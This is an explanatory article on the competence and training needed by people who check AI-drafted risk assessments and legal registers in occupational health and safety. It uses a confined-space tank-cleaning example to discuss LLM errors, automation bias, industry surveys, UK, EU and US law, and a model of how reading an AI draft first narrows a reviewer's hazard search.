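# Competence and training for people who review AI output in occupational health and safety

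## What AI drafts in safety work and what the reviewer has to check

Much of occupational health and safety, the prevention of injuries and illnesses that work can cause, depends on documents. Before a dangerous job, someone writes down what could go wrong, how bad it could be, what precautions to take and what the law requires. Safety practitioners now get first drafts of these documents from large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT that learn from large amounts of text and generate new text on request. A reviewer then reads the draft and accepts, corrects or rejects it. Employers who use AI this way generally count on the reviewer to stop a bad draft before anyone works from it.

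### Three documents for one job

For example, a worker may have to climb into a steel factory tank that used to hold a petroleum product and clean it with solvent. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Great Britain's workplace health and safety regulator, would class this tank as a confined space, meaning a largely enclosed place with a foreseeable risk of fire, explosion, loss of consciousness, asphyxiation or drowning. The job calls for a hazard identification, a risk assessment and an up-to-date legal register.

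Hazard identification means finding what in a job or workplace could cause harm, before judging how likely or severe the harm is. It starts on site. HSE's *Steps needed to manage risk* tells employers to look around the workplace at how people work, what chemicals they use and what state the premises are in. It also tells them to check accident records, talk to workers, and consider non-routine work such as cleaning and maintenance. The checklist in the Institution of Occupational Safety and Health (IOSH) professional body's *Understanding risk assessment* also begins with walking the workplace and consulting workers.

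A good hazard list for the tank covers more than "solvent fumes". HSE's code of practice, *Safe work in confined spaces* (2014), describes how flammable vapour can stay trapped under scale even after cleaning, and how disturbing old sludge can release gas. Liquid or vapour can also leak in from neighbouring pipework that nobody has isolated. The cleaning chemical adds more vapour and may react with residue in the tank. An ordinary lamp could ignite the mixture.

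Rusting can also use up the oxygen in a steel vessel that has stood closed for some time. Normal air is 20.9% oxygen. Below 16%, a person can lose consciousness and die, generally without sensing anything wrong. HSE describes a case in which water had got into a closed compartment of a crane and the steel had rusted. Two men went in to deal with a hydraulic fault. One passed out within a minute, and the other got out feeling lightheaded. Two more men went in to save the first, and the lack of oxygen overcame them both. Two of the three men who were overcome died.

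In a risk assessment, the assessor takes the list of hazards, judges the likelihood and severity of harm from each, and decides which controls are needed. A useful assessment records who might be harmed and how, what the employer already does about it, what else has to be done, who will do it and by when. For the tank, the assessor first has to decide whether anyone needs to go in, since the law forbids entry where there is a reasonably practicable way to do the work from outside. Water jets or long-handled tools might be enough. If they aren't, the assessment has to cover isolating the pipes, ventilating the space, testing the air and getting an unconscious person out. HSE warns employers not to rely on the emergency services alone for rescue.

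HSE's code allows a "model" assessment that covers several similar spaces, such as a run of manholes. The conditions, activities, risks and precautions must be the same in each, and the assessor must identify any difference that would change the conclusions. An AI draft for a tank is like a model assessment of tanks in general, so the reviewer has to find out how the actual tank differs.

A legal register is an organisation's maintained list of the health and safety laws that apply to it, what each requires and how it complies. The tank job would bring in at least these:

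- the Confined Spaces Regulations 1997, on avoiding entry, safe systems of work and emergency arrangements
- the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999, which contain the general duty to assess risk
- the Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002, for the solvent and the residues
- the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, for the equipment

A register needs more than the titles of regulations. A good entry for the Confined Spaces Regulations would set out the duty to arrange for rescue and point to the rescue plan for the specific tank. Somebody also has to keep the register current. HSE's 2014 code refers to the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007, which the government replaced in 2015. An LLM trained on the code could put the 2007 title into a register today, and the entry would look just like the correct ones around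 it.

### How an LLM produces the draft

An LLM writes a document piece by piece, repeatedly calculating which word or fragment of a word is likely to come next and adding one. It bases each calculation on the user's request, any attached material and the text it has written so far. The probabilities come from patterns in its training text, and many risk assessments, safety guidance documents and regulations have been published for it to learn from. The draft therefore has the headings, vocabulary and tone of competent safety work, whether or not its contents fit the job or anyone has visited the site.

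The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025) describes a small demonstration. Communications staff in the chemical engineering department asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of a simple experiment with hydrochloric acid and gave it no other context. Although the department works with pathogens, high-powered lasers and superconducting magnets, ChatGPT wrote the assessment for a secondary school. It named the location as a school science laboratory and recommended disposing of the acid under school or local guidelines.

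This was a single, deliberately lazy request, so it's weak evidence about what a careful user would get. Someone who describes the tank and attaches drawings and photographs will get a more specific draft, but the model still has only what that person supplied. If nobody has measured the oxygen or checked whether the inlet valve closes properly, the draft can't contain those results, though it may well include a sentence that appears to report them.

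In the training slides *Proceed with Caution* (2026), safety staff at Michigan Technological University worry less about wild errors than about drafts that are mostly right and confidently worded but missing a few precise controls that keep people alive. They also describe understaffed teams who tidy the wording of such drafts but never check the steps against the site. The slides list legal errors too: federal US rules where a stricter state rule applies, American standards blended with Canadian ones, and citations to sections that don't exist, a kind of fabrication often called hallucination. They put the hallucination rate for generic models at 15% but name no source, so the slides are best read as a practitioner's account of what to look for.

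### How a check goes wrong

Suppose the draft for the tank has two faults. It recommends a dust mask against solvent vapour, which a dust mask doesn't stop, and it doesn't mention rust or oxygen.

Approving the dust mask is a commission error, which means accepting something wrong that the AI stated. Overlooking the missing oxygen hazard is an omission error, which means failing to notice something the AI left out. A reviewer who looks up each claim in the draft has a fair chance of catching the dust mask, but that check won't reveal the oxygen hazard because the draft doesn't mention it. The reviewer has to identify it from knowledge of steel tanks or by looking at this one.

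Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself, and it can lead to both errors. A reviewer who is given a list of twelve hazards that looks complete may stop looking for more.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output more often than its accuracy justifies. If 70 drafts in 100 are fit to use and a reviewer passes 95, at least 25 bad drafts have gone through. If 95 were fit to use, the same pass rate might be reasonable. So nobody can tell whether a reviewer relies on AI too much without knowing how often the drafts are wrong.

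Deskilling is the gradual loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over. Reviewers need to be able to identify hazards unaided to notice what an AI-written list omits, but they stop practising that skill once the AI writes the list.

### How common the practice is

The most detailed British evidence is *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), in which HSE scientists collected 247 examples of AI use across 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey, open from August to November 2024, supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff added the rest from their own knowledge and contacts. The most common specific use was generating health and safety documents, with 62 examples (25.1%), followed by computer vision at 10.1%. The document category includes risk assessments, procedures and policies, with no separate count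 for legal registers.

One respondent reported that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, wrote their company's safety documents with more than 90% accuracy, but didn't explain how they arrived at that number. Managers reviewed every document, and the company didn't use the tool for high-risk operations, which presumably included confined-space entry.

Respondents identified two risks of using AI: over-reliance, leading to a loss of vigilance and deskilling, and assessments that miss or underrate hazards. The difficulties they reported were a shortage of trained, competent people to work with AI and a long learning curve for everyone else. They also stressed the need to check the content. Chambers and colleagues don't say how many respondents raised each concern.

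The 25.1% is a share of the reported examples, so it doesn't measure what proportion of firms draft safety documents with AI. The survey team recruited largely through LinkedIn, and people chose whether to answer. The invitation, in HSE's *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024), asked for examples of AI on trial or in use, so a firm with no AI had little reason to reply. The researchers removed 47 entries that were duplicates, wish lists or otherwise invalid, including some complaints about AI. An automated classifier sorted the examples, with about 87% accuracy on a sample of 100. Chambers and colleagues state that the data are not statistically representative. The survey is also two years old, which is a long time for this technology.

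*The Safety Shift* (2026), a newer US survey by Wolters Kluwer and the National Safety Council, found much wider use. It covered 1,053 professionals in February and March 2026, nearly all of them managers or senior staff in safety or operations. Twenty percent reported extensive use of AI in their safety programmes, 62% moderate or limited use, and 16% pilots or exploration. Only 2% reported none. The National Safety Council is a nonprofit, but Wolters Kluwer sells safety management software under the name Enablon and has an obvious interest in showing that AI adoption is widespread. The survey also counts maintenance prediction and data analytics as AI, so not all of the 82% who use it are drafting risk assessments with an LLM.

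Over-reliance was also the most common worry in the American survey, cited by 51% of respondents. Press releases from the National Safety Council and Wolters Kluwer give 65%, but in the full report that is the highest figure among organisations that feel less ready for AI. Job losses or deskilling worried 30%.

Respondents ranked AI, technology and data skills above regulatory knowledge and field experience when asked what junior safety staff will need most, and 44% expect automation or AI to help make up for retiring staff. But field experience is what would prompt a reviewer to ask about oxygen in a rusty tank, and the people retiring have most of it.

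Other surveys found lower rates of AI use. In summer 2024 the Institute for Work & Health, a Canadian research organisation, surveyed 810 safety professionals in Ontario and British Columbia. About a quarter said their organisation used AI for health and safety, and about half said it did not (*Differences in firm-level AI use for health and safety*, 2025). In Britain, the training company Astutis found in 2026 that one in ten respondents actively used AI and another 29% were at the pilot stage (UK Construction Media, *Majority of UK safety professionals warn of AI over-reliance risk*). In the same survey, 84% said they lacked the skills to use AI effectively or would need more training. Astutis sells training, so that figure calls for the same caution as Wolters Kluwer's.

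The estimates range from one in ten to four in five, and they aren't directly comparable because the surveys differ in country, date, seniority of respondents and what they count as AI. None of them measures how many risk assessments or legal registers now begin as AI drafts. They do show that the practice is well past the experimental stage in some organisations, and that the people involved already worry about whether anyone is checking properly.

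### Three views of what the reviewer needs

People disagree about what makes a human check effective. One view is that existing safety competence is enough, because a person competent to assess a tank from scratch can also judge an assessment of it written by a person or an AI. Another is that reviewers also need AI-specific competence, because LLM drafts fail in ways that ordinary safety training doesn't prepare people for. A third is that the order of work matters more than the reviewer's skill, because even an expert who reads the AI's list of hazards before making their own may never think of a hazard the list omits.

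## The view that existing safety competence is enough

People who think existing safety competence is enough see AI as one more source of drafts. Employers had to use competent people in safety work long before LLMs, and already had to deal with drafts from elsewhere, such as a consultant's report, a trade association's template or a reused assessment from the previous year. They argue that a safety adviser who can check a consultant's risk assessment can also check one written by an LLM.

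### What safety law already requires

In Great Britain the argument rests on two duties. Regulation 3 of the *Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999* requires every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks to its own staff and to anyone else its work affects. The employer must review the assessment if there is reason to suspect it is no longer valid, or if the work changes significantly. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025) still described the duty in these terms. Regulation 3 doesn't specify who or what may write the first draft. If an assessment of the tank fails to identify the lack of oxygen, it is inadequate whether a manager, a consultant or an LLM drafted it.

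The regulations don't define "suitable and sufficient". *Management of health and safety at work* (2000), an older HSE code of practice and guide, required assessors to observe how people really did the work, since this might differ from the works manual. It also let employers start from a trade association's "model" assessment, as long as they adapted it to their own workplace and added any hazards it didn't mention. So more than twenty years before ChatGPT, HSE expected employers to look for omissions in documents somebody else had written.

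Regulation 7 requires every employer, with a few exceptions for the self-employed and for partnerships, to appoint one or more competent persons to help them. A person is competent if they have "sufficient training and experience or knowledge and other qualities" to assist properly. The test doesn't require a particular certificate or number of years, and it depends on the task. According to HSE's *A competent person*, the level of competence required depends on how complex the situation is. A shopkeeper might well be competent to check an AI draft for a stockroom, but a draft for the tank needs a reviewer who knows confined spaces.

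Regulation 7 also requires employers to give their competent persons adequate time and means, which is easy to forget when AI speeds up the writing. If a firm goes from producing five assessments a week to fifty, with the same adviser checking them, it may be in breach however well qualified the adviser is.

Some reviewers are not appointed under regulation 7. For example, a supervisor may check AI drafts as a small part of another job. The employer is still responsible for the assessment, and HSE told employers in the 2000 code to secure competence through training, particularly for people who carry out risk assessments.

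The law firm Ashfords applied both regulations to AI in *AI and health and safety* (2023). It concluded that a competent person may use AI, and that AI may help to show the necessary knowledge, but that it can't replace the person's skills and experience. The article cites HSE guidance but no court decisions, so this is a lawyer's reading rather than settled law. The claim about knowledge also needs qualifying, because someone whose only knowledge of confined spaces comes from an LLM has nothing independent to check its output against.

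Britain first introduced its regulations as the main way to implement the EU's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), known as the Framework Directive, so the European duties are similar. Under the directive, employers must designate workers to deal with protection and prevention, and those workers must have "the necessary capabilities and the necessary means". An employer without competent staff must bring in outside help but remains responsible. Each member state defines the necessary capabilities, so the exact test varies.

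The directive also requires employers to give workers safety training when they introduce new technology, and to adapt that training to new or changed risks. If an LLM creates new risks in a workplace, then, there is already a duty to train people for them. (The EU AI Act deals with AI literacy separately.)

In the United States the requirement for a competent person is narrower. According to Safety and Health Magazine's *OSHA standards and the 'competent person'*, it appears in many construction and maritime standards but in only four subparts of the general industry standards. The federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), says in *Competent Person* that in construction the person must be "capable of identifying existing and predictable hazards in the surroundings or working conditions" and have "authorization to take prompt corrective measures". A head-office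 reviewer who notices that nobody has tested the oxygen but has no power to stop the job would not meet the second condition.

In a letter to a Nevada company, OSHA (1992) used excavation work to show how specific the competence needed to identify hazards can be. A competent person there needs specific training in soil analysis, protective systems and the excavation standard, and OSHA doesn't consider anyone without it capable of identifying the hazards. OSHA adds that a "qualified" person, such as an engineer, may have more technical expertise and still lack skill in recognising hazards. Under this approach, general intelligence or skill with software would not make up for never having learned how trenches collapse.

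Many organisations also follow ISO 45001, *Occupational health and safety management systems* (2018), a voluntary international standard that defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". Its definition of a worker includes managers and contractors, so it also covers an outside consultant who reviews AI drafts under the organisation's control.

Clause 7.2, as quoted by the training company Auditor Training Online, requires the organisation to work out what competence its workers need and ensure that they have it, "including the ability to identify hazards". Where applicable, the organisation must also act to acquire and maintain that competence, check whether the action worked and keep evidence. The clause therefore requires more than hiring someone with a diploma. An employer whose reviewers no longer practise hazard identification because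 an LLM does it for them would have trouble showing that it maintains their competence.

ISO is revising the standard for the first time since 2018. The Swiss certification body SQS reports in *Revision of ISO 45001:2027* that consultation on the draft ran from June 16 to September 8, 2026, and expects publication no earlier than April 2027. DNV, another certification body, thinks the second half of 2027 is likely. DNV's list of the main changes, which it says is incomplete, includes considering new and changing technologies when identifying hazards, but mentions no change to clause 7.2. The text may still change, but so far there is little sign that ISO thinks AI calls for a different kind of competence.

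### HSE's approach to AI

HSE takes a similar view in the statement of its regulatory approach to AI. It says that most of the law it enforces comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so the law applies "regardless of the technology being used". HSE wants AI risk to become familiar enough that employers manage it like any other risk.

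This kind of law has an advantage when tools change quickly. Detailed rules for checking the output of a 2023 model would already be out of date, but rusting steel still uses up the oxygen in a tank, so a reviewer who understands that hazard can use the same knowledge to check the output of newer models.

HSE also states that employers must carry out a risk assessment for uses of AI that affect health and safety at work, and reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable. It doesn't say whether using AI to draft a risk assessment counts. It seems that it would, at least where people will rely on the document when they enter a tank. If so, an employer would have to consider how the LLM could go wrong, how the reviewer could miss the error, and what to do about both.

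HSE's plans for 2026/27 include new guidance to clarify how health and safety regulation applies to AI. They also include a research project, ThinkSHARP, on how cognitive offloading (letting a tool do thinking that a person would otherwise do) affects human performance in major hazard industries and critical infrastructure. Neither item was in the version of HSE's statement from the end of December 2025. HSE evidently believes that existing law covers AI, but that employers need help applying it and that AI's effect on people's thinking needs study.

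### Skill in the content

Robert Birnie, risk and assurance manager at the New Zealand Institute of Safety Management (NZISM), wrote the July 2026 editorial in the *New Zealand Journal of Health and Safety Practice*. In *AI and Safety* (2026), he argues that someone skilled in the content can judge whether an LLM's output is valid and apply it properly. He uses himself as a contrasting example, since he has managed technology risk for 15 years but isn't a health and safety practitioner. He writes that it would be foolish for him to ask an LLM for health and safety information and use the answer without a second thought, because he wouldn't know whether it was correct and might need extensive work to find out.

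Birnie's example is useful because he has the kind of knowledge that an AI course might offer. He understands technology risk and is wary of systems whose workings the user can't see, but he still doesn't think he could check a hazard list. He advises people near the edge of their competence to bring in a peer who knows the field. He describes managing AI risk as "more evolutionary than revolutionary" and doesn't think practitioners need to become AI experts.

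AI therefore doesn't widen what a practitioner may sign off. A few years ago, if an adviser who had only ever worked in offices and warehouses had been asked by her employer to assess the tank, she would have struggled to write the first page and realised she should call someone else. An LLM can now give her a finished-looking document in about a minute. She knows no more about confined spaces, so she still shouldn't approve it, but the difficulty that used to stop her has gone. The same applies to a British adviser with an AI-written legal register for a factory in Texas.

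In practice, the view is most useful as a test for choosing reviewers. For any AI draft, an employer can ask whether the reviewer could have produced a sound assessment without it. If not, the employer needs a different reviewer, and training in how to write prompts will not change that.

Birnie shows convincingly that a reviewer without safety knowledge can't do the job. But he offers no data on how often skilled practitioners find the faults in AI drafts, so his editorial leaves open whether a reviewer who has that knowledge will use it.

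### Whether knowledge of the work protects the reviewer's judgement

The legal tests all concern what a person knows about the work and can do, but they don't address how reading a fluent draft changes that person's judgement.

Suppose an adviser has twenty years' experience of tanks. On Monday she inspects one with a blank sheet of paper, sees rust around the hatch and notes that oxygen may be low. On Tuesday she sits at her desk with an AI draft for a similar tank. It lists twelve real hazards, and she agrees with each one and signs. She passes the test in regulation 7 on both days, because her training, experience and knowledge are the same. If automation bias made her stop looking for other hazards on Tuesday, the test would not detect it. OSHA's definition has the same gap, because "capable of identifying" hazards describes an ability, which she still has on Tuesday.

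Safety practitioners have used model assessments for decades, and these could mislead people in this way too. But a trade association's template is visibly generic, whereas an LLM can put the tank's number, the name of the solvent and today's date into its draft. The reviewer then has less to remind her that nobody has yet compared the draft with the real tank.

People who hold the view reply, with good grounds, that competence has always included knowing the limits of one's tools and of oneself. In 2000, HSE listed "an awareness of the limitations of one's own experience and knowledge" as part of competence even for simple situations, along with the willingness and ability to get outside help. Birnie tells practitioners to consider what they do and don't know about the tool, the content and themselves, and to ask whether they would notice if a system they rely on had failed. ISO's definition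 may support the view even more, because it covers applying knowledge to get the intended result. By that standard, an adviser who knows all about oxygen but regularly approves drafts that omit it isn't competent at reviewing drafts.

The reply is a substantial concession, however, because if competence includes knowing how LLM drafts tend to fail, somebody has to teach that to advisers who qualified before LLMs existed. Whether to call that knowledge part of existing competence or an addition to it is then mostly a question of wording. The remaining dispute is over the prediction that experienced practitioners will catch the errors in AI drafts without special training or a change in how they work.

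Self-knowledge also has limits. An adviser can easily tell that she has never studied Texas law, but it is much harder for her to notice that she stopped looking for hazards too soon, because a list with one missing reads the same as a complete one. Asking for help when unsure is sound advice, but it doesn't help an adviser who doesn't realize she has missed something. Only tests of their work can establish how often competent reviewers make this mistake.

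## The view that reviewers need AI-specific competence as well

People who hold this view agree that whoever checks the tank assessment must know about tanks. But they think an experienced adviser has mostly learned to check other people's work, and that an LLM makes its mistakes in different places, so she could check a draft carefully and still miss them.

### How AI errors differ from a colleague's

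If a trainee writes the tank assessment without understanding ventilation, it will usually show. The ventilation section will be short, or in a different style because he copied it, or he'll have left a question in the margin. Advisers learn to slow down when they see such signs. An LLM writes just as fluently about things it has no information on, so its text lacks these signs.

A person's knowledge also tends to be consistent. A trainee who correctly explains how to clear vapour from the tank almost certainly knows that a dust mask won't stop it, so his reviewer can concentrate on the difficult passages and trust the easy ones. Reviewing an LLM's output this way is unsafe, because it may explain correctly how to clear vapour and then recommend a dust mask two lines later.

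The wording of a request also affects an LLM's output more than it affects a trainee's. Asked to "write a risk assessment for entering the tank to clean it", an LLM may well write about entry without raising whether anyone needs to go in. A trainee who had attended one lecture on confined spaces would probably ask. The same request can also produce a different list of hazards the next day, because LLM tools usually choose each word with some randomness.

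AI may also invent a regulation and give it a section number. A trainee is very unlikely to do this, though he may cite a regulation that the government has since replaced. A reviewer who is used to human drafts will check whether a rule applies to the job, but may not think to check whether it exists.

It's debatable how far these are differences in kind. Consultants also paste in fluent boilerplate, and trade association templates have always left things out. The tools also keep changing, and many can now search the web and read drawings, which should make invented sources and generic text less common. So the argument depends on what current tools get wrong in safety documents, which has to be measured.

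### What the reviewer would have to learn

A reviewer first needs to see what information the tool had, which means the request, any attached files and whatever the tool looked up. If someone supplied the solvent's safety data sheet but no drawing of the pipework, everything in the draft about isolating pipes is generic, however specific it sounds, and any valve number would have no basis. Employers can make this check easy by keeping the request and attachments with the draft.

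She also needs to know how LLM drafts are likely to fail, so that she can focus her review on those failures. The tank draft might omit hazards, cite foreign or outdated rules, state site conditions that nobody has checked, or give controls too vague to carry out, such as "ensure adequate ventilation".

To trace a claim to its source, the reviewer has to open the source, find the passage and check that it supports the claim. For example, a draft might say that HSE requires a fresh air test every two hours and link to the confined spaces code. The code is real, but it may contain no such rule. Asking the LLM whether its reference is correct isn't an independent check, because the answer comes from the same process that produced the reference.

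A reviewer checking an AI-generated list of hazards for cleaning a tank can test it by changing the request. If she adds that the tank is steel, rusty and has been shut for six months, and low oxygen now appears in the list, then the first request left out a fact the tool needed. If she asks for ways to clean the tank without mentioning entry, she can see whether the tool suggests working from outside. But even ten consistent drafts can all omit the same hazard, since they come from the same model. Leading questions are also unreliable, because an LLM's answer may just reflect what the user seems to think.

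The reviewer has to judge when not to use the tool. It might suggest useful questions for a site visit or tidy up the finished assessment, but it can't establish whether the air in the tank is safe to breathe. If nobody has the measurements yet, or nobody available could judge the answer, she should not use the tool. The company in HSE's survey that kept GPT-4 away from high-risk operations had a rule of this kind.

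Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to reject the output, which no course can give her. If the contractor's crew is already waiting at the hatch and only a production manager can send the assessment back, she can't stop the job even if she knows the assessment is wrong. OSHA's definition of a competent person already includes the authority to act. For AI drafts, the employer would have to extend that authority to rejecting the document, and allow time to write a new one.

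Some of this isn't new, since a careful adviser would always have asked a consultant what he saw on site and looked up the references he cited. Predicting where an LLM will fail and testing it with altered requests are more clearly new, and few advisers who qualified before LLMs became common can have learned either in their training. None of this replaces knowledge of the work, because a reviewer who doesn't know that rust matters wouldn't think of adding it to the request.

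### The duty of AI literacy in EU law

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the clearest legal expression of this view because it treats competence with AI as separate from competence in the job. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and to deployers, who use them in their work, such as an employer whose adviser drafts risk assessments with ChatGPT. The Act also covers deployers outside the EU when people inside it use the AI's output, so a consultancy in Leeds that drafts an assessment for a tank in Rotterdam would have to comply.

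Article 4 of the EU AI Act sets a duty on AI literacy, which the Act defines as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The duty began to apply on February 2, 2025, according to *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026) by the think tank Interface. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the article with a weaker version on July 27, 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

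| | Article 4 until July 2026 | Article 4 since July 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's duty | Take measures to ensure AI literacy, "to their best extent" | Take measures to "support the development of AI literacy" |
| Level required | "Sufficient" | No specific level that the employer must guarantee for any individual |
| What the employer must consider | Staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context of use and the people on whom it uses the AI | The same |
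| Duties of public bodies | None in this article | The Commission and member states must support employers, and the Commission must publish practical examples |

The duty is still compulsory, and even the old version asked only for best efforts, but the new version drops the standard for judging the result. Under the old version, an inspector could have asked whether the tank reviewer knew enough about AI to check drafts for confined spaces. Now the employer can answer by showing what it did to help her learn. The employer must still consider the context, so a general video on writing emails with ChatGPT would be hard to defend as preparation for checking a tank assessment.

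In the preamble to the change, the European Union explains that strict obligations didn't suit every type of provider and deployer and added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. Neither reason shows that reviewers can do without AI-specific knowledge, and the EU still calls AI literacy a strategic priority.

Article 4 covers staff and others "dealing with the operation and use of AI systems" on the employer's behalf, which would include an outside consultant who runs the employer's tool. It doesn't specify whether it covers a reviewer who only receives the finished draft, though checking the draft is surely part of using the system.

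### Oversight of high-risk systems

The Act has stricter oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 deals mainly with design, and requires providers to build these systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their capacities and limits, notice when something is wrong and interpret the output correctly. Those people must also be able to disregard or override the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

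Article 14 also requires the design to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which it describes as a tendency to rely or over-rely on output automatically. Overseers can be aware of this bias and still fail to resist it, and the article sets no test of whether they resist it.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This is much closer than Article 4 to what the tank reviewer needs, because it ties competence to a particular task and includes the authority to act. Neither article mentions tracing claims to their sources or testing a system by changing the request, although an employer could reasonably count both as part of the necessary competence.

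Neither article applies yet. The European Union has postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2, 2028. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), Annex III systems already on the market by the 2027 date will have to meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, and systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030.

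### Whether a drafting tool would be high-risk

An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first applies if the system is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or is itself a regulated product, and the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. Under the amended definition, a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that serves to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure would endanger people or property. This route is unlikely to apply to a tool that writes documents about a tank. Although a bad risk assessment can endanger people, the tool isn't normally a component of the tank or of any other regulated product.

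The second route is Annex III. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission explains that the annex names eight broad areas and an exhaustive list of uses within them. Whether a system is on the list depends on its intended purpose, as the provider defines it, even if a person checks the output.

Two of the areas come close to safety work. One is critical infrastructure, where the list covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's preamble gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. If the tank belonged to a gas supplier, software that monitored pressure in its network might qualify, but a tool that drafts a cleaning assessment for someone to read probably wouldn't.

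The other area is employment. In the law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, this covers AI that makes decisions affecting terms of work, promotion or termination, allocates tasks according to individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates performance. A product that lists the hazards in a tank does none of these things. If it also used workers' attendance and past conduct to choose who goes into the tank, it would be much closer to the shift scheduler that the European Commission gives as an example of a high-risk system.

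The Commission's examples for employment also include a parcel-tracking system and a desk-booking tool, both of which fall outside the list. None of the examples concerns drafting risk assessments or legal registers, but the Commission cautions that they aren't exhaustive. The guidelines are also only a draft, and even the final version won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

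Even for a listed use, a provider can exempt a system that performs only a preparatory task, as long as it doesn't profile people. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that gives an official references to the relevant legal provisions, which is close to what a basic legal register tool does. A tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case can't use this exemption. A draft that rates the fire risk in the tank as low and chooses the controls would be such a recommendation. The drafting tool still isn't high-risk, because its use isn't on the list, but the Commission evidently thinks such output can influence a decision even when a person makes it.

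Under the Act's current text, then, a tool that only drafts risk assessments or legal registers is probably not high-risk, even if it drafts the assessment for a potentially fatal job. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, because the Act classifies tools by listed use, not by the harm that one bad output could do. This could change, because the Commission can add uses within the existing areas if they pose at least as much risk as uses already listed.

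For now, the softened Article 4 is the AI-specific competence rule that applies to most of these tools. The Framework Directive's older duties to use capable people and to train workers when new technology arrives also apply. An employer who wants a more demanding standard could voluntarily adopt Article 26(2) and write down what competence, training, authority and support the tank reviewer needs.

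### Whether AI literacy is too vague and ages too fast

Critics can object that "AI literacy" is too vague to assess. The Act's definition would cover both an hour-long video on how chatbots work and a day spent finding faults in confined-space assessments. A certificate from either would be weak evidence that the holder would notice when an assessment had left out an oxygen hazard. The 2026 amendment makes AI literacy harder to assess, because employers no longer have to guarantee any particular level of it.

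This knowledge also goes out of date quickly. An adviser who took a course in early 2023 may have learned that chatbots can't look up current law. Many now can, so she has less reason to expect an invented regulation and more reason to check whether a real one supports the claim it is cited for. Her training may even mislead her if she keeps looking for the faults chatbots had in 2023.

Both criticisms are fair for general courses, but the abilities listed above are specific enough to test. An employer could plant three faults in a tank assessment (the dust mask, a replaced regulation and no mention of oxygen) and count how many the reviewer finds. This is called a seeded-error test, and it measures her performance on the job in question, regardless of any certificate. It can't show by itself whether AI training produced the result, since a good score might come entirely from her knowledge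 of tanks.

Some items on the list will matter with any model: finding out what information the tool had, opening the source behind a claim and having the authority to say no. Knowledge of typical failures and of how a tool responds to changed requests needs regular updating. An employer that switches to a new tool would have to repeat the test with drafts from that tool, because reviewers who were good at finding the old tool's mistakes may miss the new one's.

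## The view that the order of work matters more than the reviewer's skill

Reviewers are usually trained and tested to check a draft that the AI has already written. People who hold the third view think this order causes more missed hazards than any gap in the reviewer's knowledge. They would keep the same adviser and LLM, but have the adviser inspect the tank and write down its hazards before she sees the AI's list.

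Umair Siddique sets out the case in detail in *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a theoretical paper about safety engineering for AI-controlled machines such as robots and vehicles. The title refers to how an AI-written analysis narrows its reader's thinking. Siddique worries less about false statements in the analysis than about hazards the reader overlooks because she has read it.

### How reading the draft first could weaken a review

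Siddique divides safety competence into five dimensions, with examples here from the tank: domain knowledge (knowing that rust uses up oxygen), knowledge of standards (knowing what the Confined Spaces Regulations require), operational experience (having seen how crews behave at a hatch), understanding of the context (knowing this tank's history) and judgement (deciding whether the job should go ahead). He argues that no benchmark score can capture all this, because the right answer depends on the context, every analysis is incomplete and experts can reasonably disagree. He thinks LLMs are strong on standards and paperwork. That seems generous, since Michigan Tech's safety staff warn about invented section numbers.

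He then describes four ways in which an AI-first process weakens the reviewer's own search for hazards, and gives each a number:

- **Framing (0.8).** The draft sets the boundaries of the problem, so she considers only about 80% of what could go wrong.
- **Attention (0.3).** She spends 70% of her effort verifying what the draft states, which leaves 30% for finding what it omits.
- **Doubt (0.7).** When she thinks of a hazard that the AI didn't list, she may decide it can't be important. She keeps only 70% of these findings.
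- **Time (0.6).** The AI produced the draft in minutes, so managers cut the time for the analysis by 40%.

The first three multiply to 0.168. To see what this does, imagine a job with 100 hazards. In Siddique's example, a person working alone would find 85 of them and the AI would find 65. If the AI writes the list and the reviewer keeps everything it got right, there are 35 hazards left for her to find. Her chance of finding each one falls from 85% to 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%, so she adds three:

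0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

Together they find 68 hazards, which is 17 fewer than she would have found without the AI.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these numbers in safety engineering, and says he chose values that seemed plausible given research on automation bias. He calls for controlled studies to measure them. The 68% is therefore a worked example, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the proportion of hazards that AI-assisted reviewers find.

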